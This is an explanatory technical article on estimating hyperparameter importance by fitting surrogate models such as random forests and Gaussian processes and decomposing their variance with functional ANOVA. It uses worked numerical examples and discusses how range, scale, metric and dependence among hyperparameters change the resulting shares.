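# Surrogate models and functional ANOVA for measuring hyperparameter importance

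## Hyperparameters, expensive training runs and surrogate models

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before a machine-learning model starts training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's weights) or the number of layers. Hyperparameter importance measures how much each setting affects the trained model's performance. Researchers want to know it mainly so that they can search carefully over the settings that matter and leave the rest at their defaults. Measuring it directly would take far more training runs than most people can carry out, so researchers use the runs they have to fit a statistical model that needs little compute, then calculate the importances from that model. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) is a common method for this calculation.

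### Configurations and the search space

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained a small language model, Llama 33M, on a sample of web text under many different settings. They varied six hyperparameters:

| Hyperparameter | What it controls | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | size of each update | 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| β1 | how long the optimizer remembers past gradients | 0.7 to 1 |
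| β2 | how long it remembers their squared size | 0.8 to 1 |
| Warmup steps | how many early steps the learning rate takes to reach full size | 0 to 3,000 |
| Weight decay | how strongly training pulls weights towards zero | 0.0001 to 1 |
| Dropout | share of the network's units that training switches off at random | 0 to 0.1 |

A configuration is one choice of values for all six hyperparameters, and the search space is the set of all configurations that the ranges allow. Each run ends in a score, here the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Two runs of the same configuration usually get slightly different scores, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. Lourie and colleagues therefore study the average score at each configuration. This makes performance a function with six inputs and one output, and measuring importance means finding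 which inputs change the output and by how much.

A hyperparameter's measured importance depends on the range of values it can take. The learning rate in the table spans four orders of magnitude. If the experimenters had allowed only values between 0.001 and 0.002, it would probably have looked much less important for the same model.

### Changing one setting at a time

Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014) argue in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* that the obvious experiment, changing one hyperparameter in a working configuration and retraining, shows that hyperparameter's effect only for one fixed setting of all the others.

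The effect of one hyperparameter can depend on the value of another, as one of their data sets shows. It concerns an algorithm that finds topics in documents and has three hyperparameters, including the batch size (how many documents it processes per update) and κ, which sets how quickly earlier information loses influence. κ makes a large difference when batches are small and much less when they are large. An engineer who starts from a large batch size and varies κ will therefore conclude that κ hardly matters, while one who starts from a small batch size will conclude the opposite. Each conclusion is correct for its starting point, but neither shows how much κ matters across the search space.

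Answering the broader question by brute force would require training at every combination of values. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) gives the size of such a grid as the product of the number of values per hyperparameter. Six hyperparameters with ten values each require a million training runs, and a seventh raises that to ten million. Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 configurations of their language model, enough for a grid of six hyperparameters with three values each (729 runs) but not four (4,096). Their model is tiny, and they write that extensive search is impossible for large ones.

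One can estimate importances from a random sample of configurations instead of a full grid, but the sample must still be large. Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret (2016), in *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis*, put the usual number of runs at between 1,000 and 10,000 for each importance value.

### The three-step procedure

A surrogate gets around the cost. It is a cheap model that predicts performance from the configuration, and it can produce a million predictions in the time that a single training run needs to get going. The procedure is:

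1. Collect runs. Train the real model at some number of configurations, or dig out the records of runs that somebody has already done, and note the score of each.
2. Fit a surrogate to these pairs of configuration and score.
3. Decompose the surrogate's variance. Its predictions vary over the search space, and functional ANOVA splits that variation into parts due to single hyperparameters and parts due to several acting jointly.

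Hutter and colleagues had scores for a complete grid of 288 configurations of the topic-finding algorithm, but they fitted a surrogate to only 100 of them, drawn at random. The decomposition attributed 65% of the variance to batch size alone and another 18% to the joint effect of batch size and κ.

The third step uses only the fitted surrogate, with no new training runs and no further use of the old runs' scores. Hutter and colleagues state explicitly that they split the variance of the fitted model. The 65% therefore describes the surrogate, and it applies to the algorithm only to the extent that the surrogate resembles it.

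Percentages from a bad surrogate look as precise as those from a good one, so the surrogate's accuracy has to be checked separately. If its error is low on average across the whole search space, its average prediction for each value of a hyperparameter will also be close to the truth. In the topic-finding example, Hutter and colleagues could check this against all 288 grid points, and they found close agreement. But the method is meant for cases where nobody has the full grid. The best available check is then usually to hold back some runs and see how well the surrogate predicts them, which tests it only in the parts of the search space where somebody has done runs.

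### Where the runs come from

Most people who ask about hyperparameter importance have already been searching for a good configuration, often with Bayesian optimization, which uses a surrogate of its own. After a few initial runs, the optimizer fits a surrogate to the results and uses it to pick a configuration whose predicted score is either good or very uncertain. It trains the real model with that configuration, adds the result to the data, refits the surrogate and picks again. Bergstra and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, applied methods of this type to neural networks, choosing each new configuration by its expected improvement.

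A hyperparameter search leaves a log of configurations and scores, which the first step of the procedure needs. Hutter and colleagues designed their method to use these logs, so the importance analysis requires no extra training. They tried it on logs from Auto-WEKA, a system with 768 hyperparameters that searches over learning algorithms and their settings together. For the five data sets they report, the logs held between 99 and 12,823 configurations on average, and the analysis took between two seconds and about three minutes.

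An optimizer's log covers the search space unevenly because the optimizer keeps returning to regions where it has found good scores (adaptive sampling). The variance decomposition, however, gives every region equal weight. Random search avoids this problem by drawing each configuration independently from the search space. Lourie and colleagues used it for their 1,024 runs.

### Regression trees

A regression tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the configuration, such as whether the learning rate is below 0.003 and, if so, whether there are more than 500 warmup steps. Every path through the questions ends in a leaf, where the prediction is a single number, typically the average score of the runs that ended up there. The fitting algorithm picks each question so that the scores within each of the two resulting groups of runs are as similar as possible. Because each question concerns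 only one hyperparameter, the leaves divide the search space into rectangular boxes, with a constant prediction in each. Trees cope well with hyperparameters that have no natural order, such as the choice of activation function, but they are unstable, and changing a handful of runs can produce quite a different tree.

### Random forests

A random forest reduces that instability by averaging many trees. Each tree is usually grown on a different random resample of the runs, with each question restricted to a random subset of the hyperparameters, so that the trees don't all have the same errors. The forest's prediction is the mean of the trees' predictions, and Hutter and colleagues use the variation among those predictions as a measure of uncertainty. They chose forests because these had performed best in complicated search spaces, especially ones with unordered choices and with conditional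 hyperparameters, which exist only when another hyperparameter takes certain values (for example, the number of units in a third layer when the network may have only two). The boxes also allow a computer to average a tree's predictions over all values of the other hyperparameters exactly, by adding up leaf values weighted by the size of their boxes.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process assumes that nearby configurations have similar scores. Its kernel specifies how similar, given the distance between them. The kernel usually contains a length-scale, the distance over which performance is expected to change appreciably, and each hyperparameter can have its own. If the fitted length-scale for dropout is very long, dropout has almost no effect on the surrogate's predictions. The surrogate predicts the score of an untried configuration by combining the observed scores, generally giving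 more weight to nearby runs. Each prediction has an error bar that widens away from the data.

Le Gratiet and colleagues call the kernel the most important component of a Gaussian process model, since it controls how smooth the predictions are. They warn that the popular squared exponential kernel assumes a degree of smoothness that can be unrealistic. This may be a problem for neural-network training, where a learning rate slightly too high can make a run fail outright, and a very smooth surrogate will tend to understate how abruptly performance changes. In 2014, Hutter and colleagues judged Gaussian processes best for optimizing a few numerical hyperparameters, and tree-based models better when the hyperparameters are numerous or discrete.

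### A short history

The mathematics comes from outside machine learning. In 1993 the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' published *Sensitivity Estimates for Nonlinear Mathematical Models*, which divides the variance of a model's output among its inputs. The resulting fractions are now called Sobol' indices. Engineers and statisticians wanted to calculate them for computer simulations of physical systems, but a single run can be very slow, so they also turned to surrogate models. Le Gratiet and colleagues credit Welch and colleagues, and later Oakley and O'Hagan, with bringing Gaussian processes into sensitivity analysis. A 1998 article by Jones, Schonlau and Welch on optimizing functions that are slow to evaluate used a Gaussian process both to choose new runs and to display the effects of single inputs, so the link between Bayesian optimization and importance analysis is older than its use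 in machine learning.

Bergstra and Bengio gave evidence that hyperparameter importance is worth measuring in neural networks. They trained small networks with seven hyperparameters on eight image data sets and fitted a Gaussian process to the results for each data set. They treated a short length-scale as a sign of importance, which is a different measure from a share of variance. They repeated each fit 50 times on random subsets of the runs to see how stable the answer was. Only one to four of the seven hyperparameters mattered on any one data set. The learning rate always mattered, but the others varied, with the strength of the weight penalty mattering on one data set and the number of hidden units on another. This explained why random search with eight runs did as well as or better than grids averaging 100 runs, since most runs in a grid repeat the same few values of the hyperparameters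 that matter.

Lourie and colleagues have since reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They estimated an "effective number" of hyperparameters from the distribution of the best scores in a random search. The estimate was two for each of three image classifiers with seven tuned hyperparameters, and one for each of two language models with five. This number describes the search space near the best configurations. It counts directions in that space, each of which may combine several hyperparameters, so it can't be used to identify which hyperparameters to tune.

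In 2014, Hutter and colleagues combined surrogate models with functional ANOVA. Their algorithm computed variance shares from tree-based models exactly, which researchers had previously approximated by sampling, and it was fast enough for interactive use. The software package, *fANOVA*, takes a table of configurations and scores and returns the importance of each hyperparameter and of low-order combinations.

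Many people now meet the method through Optuna, an open-source program for hyperparameter optimization from the Japanese company Preferred Networks. Preferred Networks (2024) counted more than 16,000 software applications that used Optuna. Functional ANOVA on a random forest became Optuna's default importance measure in version 2.0, in 2020, and remained so in version 4. Version 5.0, released on 7 September 2026, replaced it with PED-ANOVA, which is much faster and uses the density of good configurations instead of a random forest.

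The new default also measures a different kind of importance. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe, 2026) describes PED-ANOVA as estimating importance within the best-performing regions of the search space, whereas the old default estimated it across the whole space. A hyperparameter that ruins training at half its values and makes no difference at the rest can score high under the old default and low under the new one. The same call on the same log can now return a different ranking, so anyone comparing importance values from Optuna needs to know which version produced them.

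## How functional ANOVA divides the variance of performance

Functional ANOVA splits the surrogate's variance with arithmetic that works for any function, and a table with six entries is enough to show it. Suppose that someone trains a model at two batch sizes and three learning rates and gets these losses (a loss measures error, so lower is better):

| | Low learning rate | Middle | High | Average |
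| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small batch | 5 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Large batch | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

### Marginals, main effects and interactions

The mean of the six losses is 5. The other averages are marginals, which average the performance at one value of a hyperparameter over all values of the others. The learning rate's marginals are 5, 3 and 7, and the batch size's are 6 and 4. Hutter and colleagues weight every value in a hyperparameter's range equally in these averages.

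A main effect is a marginal minus the mean. The main effects are 0, −2 and +2 for the learning rate, and +1 and −1 for the batch size. If the two hyperparameters acted separately, the mean plus the two main effects would equal every loss in the table. For a small batch at a high learning rate, this sum is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, but the loss is 10. The interaction in that cell is the difference, 10 − 8 = 2. The same subtraction gives −1, −1 and +2 along the small-batch row and +1, +1 and −2 along the large-batch row.

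In symbols, let f(x₁, x₂) be the loss at learning rate x₁ and batch size x₂, and let a₁ and a₂ be the marginals. Then:

- f₀ = the average of f over the search space
- f₁(x₁) = a₁(x₁) − f₀
- f₂(x₂) = a₂(x₂) − f₀
- f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, x₂) − f₀ − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)

The same subtraction gives the interactions of more hyperparameters. The interaction of three hyperparameters is their joint marginal minus the mean, their three main effects and their three pairwise interactions.

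Many other splits would add up to the same losses. For example, one could move the batch size's main effect into the interaction table and say that batch size has no effect of its own. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two yes-or-no inputs. The functions "both are on" and "at least one is on" can each be written as two main effects plus an interaction of the same size, based on whether exactly one input is on, even though they look like different kinds of interaction. Functional ANOVA removes the ambiguity by requiring every row and column of an interaction table to average to zero, as they do above. An interaction then contains only the variation that no smaller set of inputs can account for.

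### Why the variances add up

The variance V is the average squared distance from the mean. In the table, the squared distances are 0, 4, 25, 0, 4 and 1, so V is 34/6, or about 5.67. The variance of each part is the average of its square. These variances add up to V when the hyperparameters are independent, meaning that the weights on the values of one are the same at every value of the others.

This follows from squaring both sides of f − f₀ = f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂ and averaging over the search space. The squared terms give V₁, V₂ and V₁₂, and the cross terms average to zero. For example, averaging f₁ times f₁₂ over x₂ first, with x₁ held constant, gives zero because f₁ doesn't change and f₁₂ averages to zero along x₂. The same argument works for any two different parts, because at least one contains a hyperparameter that the other lacks. Hence V = V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂.

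Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2018), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, give the result for any number of inputs: V is the sum of V_U over every non-empty set U of inputs. The variance share of U is V_U/V. For the six losses:

| Part | Values | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 0, −2, +2 | 16/6 | 47% |
| Batch size | +1, −1 | 6/6 | 18% |
| Interaction | −1, −1, +2 and +1, +1, −2 | 12/6 | 35% |
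| Whole function | | 34/6 | 100% |

The batch size changes the loss only at the high learning rate, where the loss is 10 with one batch size and 4 with the other. This difference produces both the main effect of batch size and the whole interaction between batch size and learning rate. A main effect therefore doesn't show that a hyperparameter matters at every value of the others.

### Total shares

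A hyperparameter's total share is its main-effect share plus the shares of all interactions that involve it. The learning rate's total share is 47 + 35 = 82%, and the batch size's is 18 + 35 = 53%.

Borgonovo and colleagues describe the main-effect share as the right guide for betting on which input, once known, would reduce the variance most. If the learning rate is known to be low or middle, the loss no longer varies. If it is high, the losses are 10 and 4, with a variance of 9. The average remaining variance is 3, which is 47% less than V = 34/6, so the learning rate's main-effect share is 47%. A total share is the fraction of the variance that remains, on average, when every other hyperparameter is fixed. For the batch size, this means fixing the learning rate, which leaves the same 3, or 53% of V.

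The difference matters most when someone wants to drop a hyperparameter from a search. Suppose two hyperparameters have two values each, and the loss is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't. Every marginal is 0.5, so both main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for all the variance. A total share of zero, however, rules out any effect on configurations that carry weight.

Total shares can add up to more than 100%, because an interaction between two hyperparameters counts toward both of their totals. Here the sum is 135%. A sum of exactly 100% would mean there are no interactions. Van Rijn and Hutter (2018) point out in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* that one could then tune each hyperparameter separately by simple hill-climbing.

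Six hyperparameters have 63 variance shares and ten have 1,023, so analysts rarely calculate them all. Hutter and colleagues' algorithm calculates shares only up to the order of interaction the user chooses. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a sampling design that estimates all main-effect and total shares from N(n + 2) evaluations, where n is the number of inputs and N is the basic sample size. With six hyperparameters and a basic sample size of 1,000, this design requires 8,000 predictions from the surrogate.

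### Changing the range

Removing the high learning rate from the search space leaves losses of 5 and 3 at each batch size, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. The learning rate then accounts for 100% of the variance, and the batch size and the interaction account for 0%.

The model and the four remaining runs are the same as before. Narrowing the learning rate's range reduced the variance it causes from 2.67 to 1, but its share of the total variance rose because the batch size had mattered only in the part of the range that was removed. The range chosen for one hyperparameter can therefore determine whether another looks important.

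In *PED-ANOVA*, Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter (2023) built a test function in which the importance ranking depends on the range of the inputs. The function is a weighted sum of the squares of four inputs, each running from −5 to 5. The first input has the largest weight when its absolute value is at least 1, and the smallest weight otherwise. It ranks first over the whole space and last when all four inputs stay between −1 and 1. Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter are interested in restricting the analysis to good configurations, but simply changing the range also moves the first input from first to last.

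### Changing the weighting

The shares of variance also depend on how much weight each hyperparameter value gets. Lengerich and colleagues argue that effects are meaningful only for a stated distribution of the inputs, and they found that the choice of distribution could change the effects dramatically. They recommend the true distribution of the data. That is reasonable for medical records, which come from a population of patients, but learning rates have no such population, so the experimenter has to choose the search space and its weighting.

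The choice can also matter a good deal in other fields. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a study by Paleari and Confalonieri of a simulation model called WARM, in which uncertainty about the input distributions changed which variables were most important in 22% of cases.

For hyperparameters, the commonest form of the problem is the choice between a raw and a logarithmic scale. Suppose that "low", "middle" and "high" in the table stand for learning rates of 0.0001 to 0.001, 0.001 to 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.1, and that the loss is constant within each band. On a logarithmic scale the three bands are equally wide, and the shares are the ones already calculated. On the raw scale the high band takes up 90% of the range, the middle one 9% and the low one 1%. The decomposition then changes completely:

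| | Logarithmic scale | Raw scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 47% | 14% |
| Batch size | 18% | 77% |
| Interaction | 35% | 9% |

Both columns use the same function and range. On the raw scale, nearly all the weight falls where the batch size matters, and the learning rate is almost always in its top band.

Optuna's functional ANOVA code fits its random forest to hyperparameter values on the raw scale, even if the user searched them on a logarithmic scale. When a learning rate spans several orders of magnitude, its share of the variance therefore mostly describes its effect within the highest one. A user can avoid this by making the exponent the hyperparameter, say from −4 to −1, and computing the learning rate from it in the training script.

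The page *van Rijn and Hutter (2018)* in the documentation of OpenML, a public database of machine-learning experiments, is a simplified rerun of their study of support vector machines. These classifiers have a hyperparameter, C, that sets how heavily training errors count. C looks rather insignificant in the rerun, which puts every hyperparameter on a uniform scale, but according to the page it is quite important on a logarithmic scale.

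### Changing the metric

The shares also depend on the scale of the output. Taking the logarithm of each loss in the table keeps the six configurations in the same order, but it raises the learning rate's share of the variance from 47% to 58% and lowers the batch size's from 18% to 14% and the interaction's from 35% to 28%.

Taking the logarithm of the error can even remove an interaction. Suppose that each of two hyperparameters, when set badly, multiplies the error by ten, so that the four possible errors are 1, 10, 10 and 100. The interaction accounts for 25% of the variance. The base-ten logarithms of these errors are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which are the sum of two main effects with no interaction. The same problem arises with language models because perplexity, a standard score, is the exponential of the cross-entropy. Two people can analyse the same runs, one using perplexity and the other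 cross-entropy, and disagree about whether two hyperparameters interact.

Analysts often transform an output to make the estimates more accurate. In *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014) warn that this can lead to misleading conclusions about the original output if the transformation changes the importance measure. Variance shares do change, so they propose measures that stay the same under any order-preserving transformation. Anyone who uses variance shares should at least choose the metric before looking at the result, and report it.

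### What a share leaves out

A variance share doesn't show the direction of an effect. The learning rate's 47% share could come from a loss that rises, falls or, as in the table, does both as the rate increases. The marginal shows the direction, and AutoML's *fanova starter*, a guide to the *fANOVA* package, tells users to plot it. In the guide's example, one pair of hyperparameters has an interaction share of 0.146 because one of them matters much more when the other is small, which only a plot of their joint marginal shows.

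The direction of a main effect is also less sensitive to the weighting than the variance shares are. Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke show that if a function only rises or only falls along each input, its main effects have the same direction under every weighting, although the ranking of the inputs can still change.

Very different functions can have identical variance shares. Suppose the learning rate is either high or low and the warmup is either short or long, with equal weight on each value. If training fails, with a loss of 1 instead of 0, only when the learning rate is high *and* the warmup is short, the two main effects and the interaction each account for a third of the variance. If *either* condition is enough to make training fail, the shares are the same, although failures are three times as common.

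A hyperparameter's share of the variance also does not identify its best value or show that it needs tuning. Van Rijn and Hutter note that a hyperparameter can cause high variance on many data sets even though the same value is nearly always best. Functional ANOVA will rate such a hyperparameter as important, but a good default would be enough.

The size of the gain from tuning is missing as well. In the table, batch size has a total share of 53%, yet the best loss is 3 at either batch size, so tuning the batch size gains nothing once the learning rate is right. Now replace every loss by ten minus itself. The small-batch row becomes 5, 7 and 0, and the large-batch row 5, 7 and 6. All the variances are unchanged, and so are all the shares. But the best loss is now 0 with a small batch and 5 with a large one, and choosing the right batch size is worth a great deal. (Some later measures use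 Shapley values, a rule for dividing a total among contributors, to split the gain itself.)

Variance also exaggerates differences in importance because it squares deviations. Watanabe and colleagues illustrate this with x₁² + x₂²/10. When both inputs have the same range, x₁ changes the function ten times as much as x₂ but contributes a hundred times as much variance, so the shares are 99% and 1%. Tuning a hyperparameter with a 1% share may still give a tenth of the improvement that tuning the leading one gives.

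### Dependent hyperparameters

The variances add up only because the weights on one hyperparameter don't depend on the values of the others. Hutter and colleagues ensure this by weighting all points in a box-shaped search space equally. Weighting configurations by how often people use them would break this independence, since engineers who raise the batch size often raise the learning rate too. Impossible combinations would also break it, for instance when a large model with a large batch does not fit in memory.

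For example, suppose two hyperparameters each take the values −1 and +1, and the loss is their sum plus a constant. There is no interaction, and with independent weights each hyperparameter gets 50% of the variance. If three-quarters of the weight is instead on configurations where the two values agree, their correlation is 0.5 and the total variance is 3. When the first hyperparameter is +1, the second usually is too, so the average loss is 1.5 above the mean, compared with 1 under independent weights. Each main effect then has a variance of 2.25, or 75% of the total. Subtracting both from the loss leaves a spurious interaction with another 25%, so the shares add up to 175%.

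Giles Hooker published a generalized decomposition for such cases in 2007. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace its central condition to work by Stone in 1994 and describe Hooker's version as a constrained least-squares problem. The method finds a function for each set of inputs so that the sum of these functions is as close as possible to the original in weighted mean square. The function for each set must be uncorrelated with every function of any smaller set inside it. An interaction between learning rate and batch size must therefore contain nothing that a function of either one alone could explain, but the two main effects may be correlated with each other. In the small example, this gives the desired solution, in which each main effect is the hyperparameter's own value, −1 or +1, and the interaction is zero.

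The variances still don't add up to the total. The main effects have a variance of 1 each, while the loss has a variance of 3. The remaining 1 is twice the main effects' covariance of 0.5. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) defines shares that include these covariances. Each hyperparameter gets (1 + 0.5)/3, or 50%, and the shares sum to 100% again. However, a share can be negative, which makes it hard to interpret as a degree of importance. For example, if the first hyperparameter has twice the effect of the second, and seven-eighths of the weight lies on configurations where their values are opposite, the formula gives 125% and −25%.

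The generalized decomposition also fails when hyperparameters are very strongly dependent. If two hyperparameters always move together, it is impossible to tell which of them changed the loss. Chastaing and colleagues prove that the decomposition is unique if, however the inputs are split into two groups, the joint density is always at least a fixed fraction of what it would be if the groups were independent.

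Computing this decomposition is harder than averaging rows and columns. For functions that are constant within cells, such as tree predictions, Lengerich and colleagues start from any valid split and repeatedly move the weighted average of each row or column out of the interaction and into a main effect. With uniform weights one pass is enough. Otherwise, the amount still to be moved shrinks at least as fast as it would by halving at every step. For continuous inputs, Ferrere and colleagues divide polynomials by the density of the inputs involved and use the resulting functions to build the decomposition, so computing it becomes a regression for their coefficients. Their theorem requires the density to stay above some positive minimum throughout the box. A search space with forbidden combinations has zero density in places, and neither their theorem nor Chastaing and colleagues' covers it.

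## Computing variance shares from a random forest

A regression tree's prediction is constant within the box each leaf covers, so the averages that functional ANOVA needs reduce to short sums over the leaves. Hutter and colleagues' 2014 algorithm calculates these sums one tree at a time.

### From leaves to shares

Each leaf of a tree has a prediction and a box, and the box is a set of allowed values for every hyperparameter. To find the marginal at a given learning rate, the algorithm picks out the leaves whose boxes include that learning rate. It weights each leaf's prediction by the fraction of the other hyperparameters' domain that the box covers, and adds up the results:

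a(u) = Σ wᵢ cᵢ, summed over the leaves i whose boxes contain u

Here u is a value of one hyperparameter, or a combination of values for several, cᵢ is the leaf's prediction, and wᵢ is the fraction of the other hyperparameters' space that the leaf covers. For a numerical hyperparameter, the fraction is the length of the interval the leaf allows divided by the length of the full range. For an unordered one, it is the number of choices the leaf allows divided by the total number. If there are several other hyperparameters, the algorithm multiplies their fractions.

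Suppose that a tree fitted to the six losses in the previous section has only three leaves:

| Leaf | Learning rate | Batch size | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | low or middle | either | 4 |
| B | high | small | 10 |
| C | high | large | 4 |

At the high learning rate, leaves B and C each cover half of the batch sizes, so the marginal is 10/2 + 4/2 = 7. At the low and middle rates, leaf A covers both batch sizes, so the marginal is 4. For a small batch, leaf A covers two-thirds of the learning rates and leaf B covers one-third, so the marginal is 8/3 + 10/3 = 6. For a large batch, leaf C replaces leaf B, and the marginal is 8/3 + 4/3 = 4.

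The mean prediction is 5, so the main effects are −1, −1 and +2 for the learning rate and +1 and −1 for the batch size. Their variances are 2 and 1. The tree's total variance is 5, so the interaction's variance is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2.

| | True shares | Three-leaf tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 47% | 40% |
| Batch size | 18% | 20% |
| Interaction | 35% | 40% |

The tree differs from the true table only at the low and middle learning rates, where it predicts a loss of 4 instead of 5 and 3, respectively. This reduces the variance of the learning rate's main effect by 0.67 and leaves the other two variances unchanged, so their shares rise only because the total is smaller. The shares are wrong even though every leaf predicts the correct average for its box.

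An optimizer's log often contains scores on single cross-validation folds, the portions of the data that a researcher holds out in turn for testing. In that case, Hutter and colleagues first fit a forest that takes the fold as an extra input. They use it to predict each configuration's average score over all folds, then fit a second forest to those averages and decompose that second forest.

### The cost of interactions

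Computing one marginal takes one pass through the leaves, so the time required is proportional to the number of leaves. Computing the shares is difficult because it requires so many marginals. With six hyperparameters of ten values each, the main effects need 60 marginals, the pairs 1,500, the triples 20,000, and the interaction of all six a million.

For a tree with L leaves and n hyperparameters of D values each, the time to calculate all shares up to order K grows like

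L·D + Σₖ C(n, k) · Dᵏ · (L·n·log D + 2ᵏ), for k from 1 to K

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k hyperparameters. Each set has Dᵏ combinations of values. The bracket contains the pass through the leaves and the subtraction of the lower-order parts.

A continuous hyperparameter can take infinitely many values, but a tree's marginal changes only where the tree has a split. The algorithm therefore needs only one marginal for each interval between neighbouring split points. In the worst case there are as many intervals as leaves, so Lᵏ replaces Dᵏ.

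In timings that Optuna published with a faster version of its code, the ordinary version took 1.7 seconds for 100 runs and 92 seconds for 1,000, using eight hyperparameters and 64 trees. Ten times as many runs took 56 times as long because more runs produce both more leaves and more intervals. The number of hyperparameters made much less difference (52 seconds for two and 71 for 32, with 1,000 runs), since the same splits are spread over more of them.

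Interactions between pairs of hyperparameters take far longer to compute than main effects. For CPLEX, an optimization program with 76 hyperparameters, Hutter and colleagues needed 143 seconds for all main effects on their slowest benchmark and about six hours for all pairwise interactions.

Memory was also a problem. The largest forests had ten trees with up to 100,000 leaves each, for 768 hyperparameters with up to 20 values. Storing a separate list of allowed values for every leaf and hyperparameter could take 15 billion entries. A split changes the allowed values of only one hyperparameter, so the algorithm reuses the existing lists for all the others, which reduces the maximum to less than a billion entries.

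### Unordered choices and large search spaces

A tree does not need a measure of distance between configurations. It can put two activation functions in one box and three in another without anyone deciding how similar they are, and computing the fraction in the marginal formula then requires only counting.

A hyperparameter also has a share of exactly zero in any tree that never splits on it. A tree fitted to 99 configurations can have at most 99 leaves and therefore 98 splits, so in Auto-WEKA's search space of 768 hyperparameters, at least 670 would have a zero share in any one tree. This is sensible when most hyperparameters have little effect. But a zero share from a small log is weak evidence that a hyperparameter is unimportant, because the tree had too few splits to include most of them.

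### Diagonal ridges

Sometimes performance depends on the ratio of two hyperparameters. Suppose training fails with a loss of 1 when the ratio of learning rate to batch size is above a threshold, and succeeds with a loss of 0 otherwise. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between failure and success is a diagonal line. If it runs from corner to corner of a square search space, the two main effects and the interaction each account for exactly a third of the variance.

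Every split in an ordinary tree runs parallel to an axis, so the tree has to approximate the diagonal by a staircase. If it divides the square into quarters, the two quarters away from the diagonal get predictions of 0 and 1, and the two on it get 0.5. Those four numbers are the sum of two main effects, and the interaction disappears completely. Dividing the quarters on the diagonal again, and then again, slowly brings it back:

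| Leaves | Each main effect | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 41.7% | 16.7% |
| 22 | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| 46 | 35.4% | 29.2% |
| Exact | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Fitted trees will place their cuts elsewhere, so the exact figures will vary. Someone who suspects a ridge can replace the learning rate with the ratio as a hyperparameter. A single split then describes the boundary, but this changes the search space.

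### Interactions that greedy splitting misses

The usual fitting algorithm is greedy. It chooses each split for the immediate reduction in error, regardless of what later splits could achieve. This fails for a pure interaction, in which two hyperparameters matter jointly but neither has a main effect. In the earlier example, the loss is 0 when two settings match and 1 when they don't, so splitting on either setting alone produces two groups with the same average loss and doesn't reduce the error. The algorithm will therefore choose any other hyperparameter with a slight effect, real or accidental, over these two.

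Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, tested this on a function with six inputs, each between 0 and 1:

10(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆

The interaction of x₁ and x₂ accounts for 68% of this function's variance, and each of the other four inputs accounts for 8%. A tuned random forest trained on 500 noisy observations had a mean squared error of 0.52, about half the function's variance of 1.03. A forest that missed the interaction entirely would give each of the other four inputs a share of 25%.

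More data helped the random forest little. Its error with a million observations was still larger than that of two modified forests with 5,000. One, Interaction Forests, can split on two inputs at once. The other, Random Split Random Forests, makes a random split before choosing the next one by its reduction in error, which can reveal the effect of the second input in a pair. Restricting each split to a random subset of the inputs increased the error here.

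Many irrelevant inputs make a pure interaction even harder to find. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) studies greedy trees on binary inputs when the output is a pure interaction of two of them. With n observations and d inputs, the probability that the path to a given configuration splits on either relevant input is at most 2(log₂ n + 2)/(d − 1). For 1,000 runs and 768 hyperparameters, this bound is about 3%.

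Pure interactions are probably rare among hyperparameters, but a ridge can come close. If the loss grows with the squared distance from the best ratio of two hyperparameters, and the line of settings with that ratio runs from corner to corner on logarithmic scales, the interaction accounts for 71% of the variance and each main effect for only 14%. Checking the forest on held-out runs should expose a failure as large as the one in Blum and colleagues' test, unless seed noise hides it.

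### Edges and depth

A tree predicts the same value from its outermost split to the edge of the search space. Suppose the range for the learning rate ends at 0.1 but an optimizer tried nothing above 0.01. The forest then extends its prediction at 0.01 over the rest of the range, which is 90% of the total on a raw scale. If training would fail at 0.05, the learning rate's variance share does not reflect this.

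A tree's depth also limits the interactions it can represent. A leaf's box depends only on the hyperparameters split on along the path to it, so a tree with at most three splits on any path has no interaction of more than three hyperparameters. A tree with one split has only a main effect, even if the real function has interactions. Depth limits in software are often too high to matter, but the number of runs also limits depth. A balanced tree with 100 leaves is about seven splits deep, so it can't represent an interaction of eight hyperparameters.

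### Averaging over trees

Hutter and colleagues decompose each tree separately and then average the variance shares, rather than decomposing the forest's average prediction. Optuna's code does the same, dividing the variance of each tree's marginal by that tree's total variance before averaging across trees.

The two procedures can give very different shares. Suppose that the learning rate raises or lowers the loss by 1 and the batch size makes no difference. Because of noise in its sample of runs, one tree adds 1 to the loss for small batches and subtracts 1 for large ones, while another tree does the reverse. In each tree, the learning rate and the batch size each account for 50% of the variance, so the averaged shares are also 50% each. In the average prediction, the two errors cancel, and the learning rate accounts for 100% of the variance.

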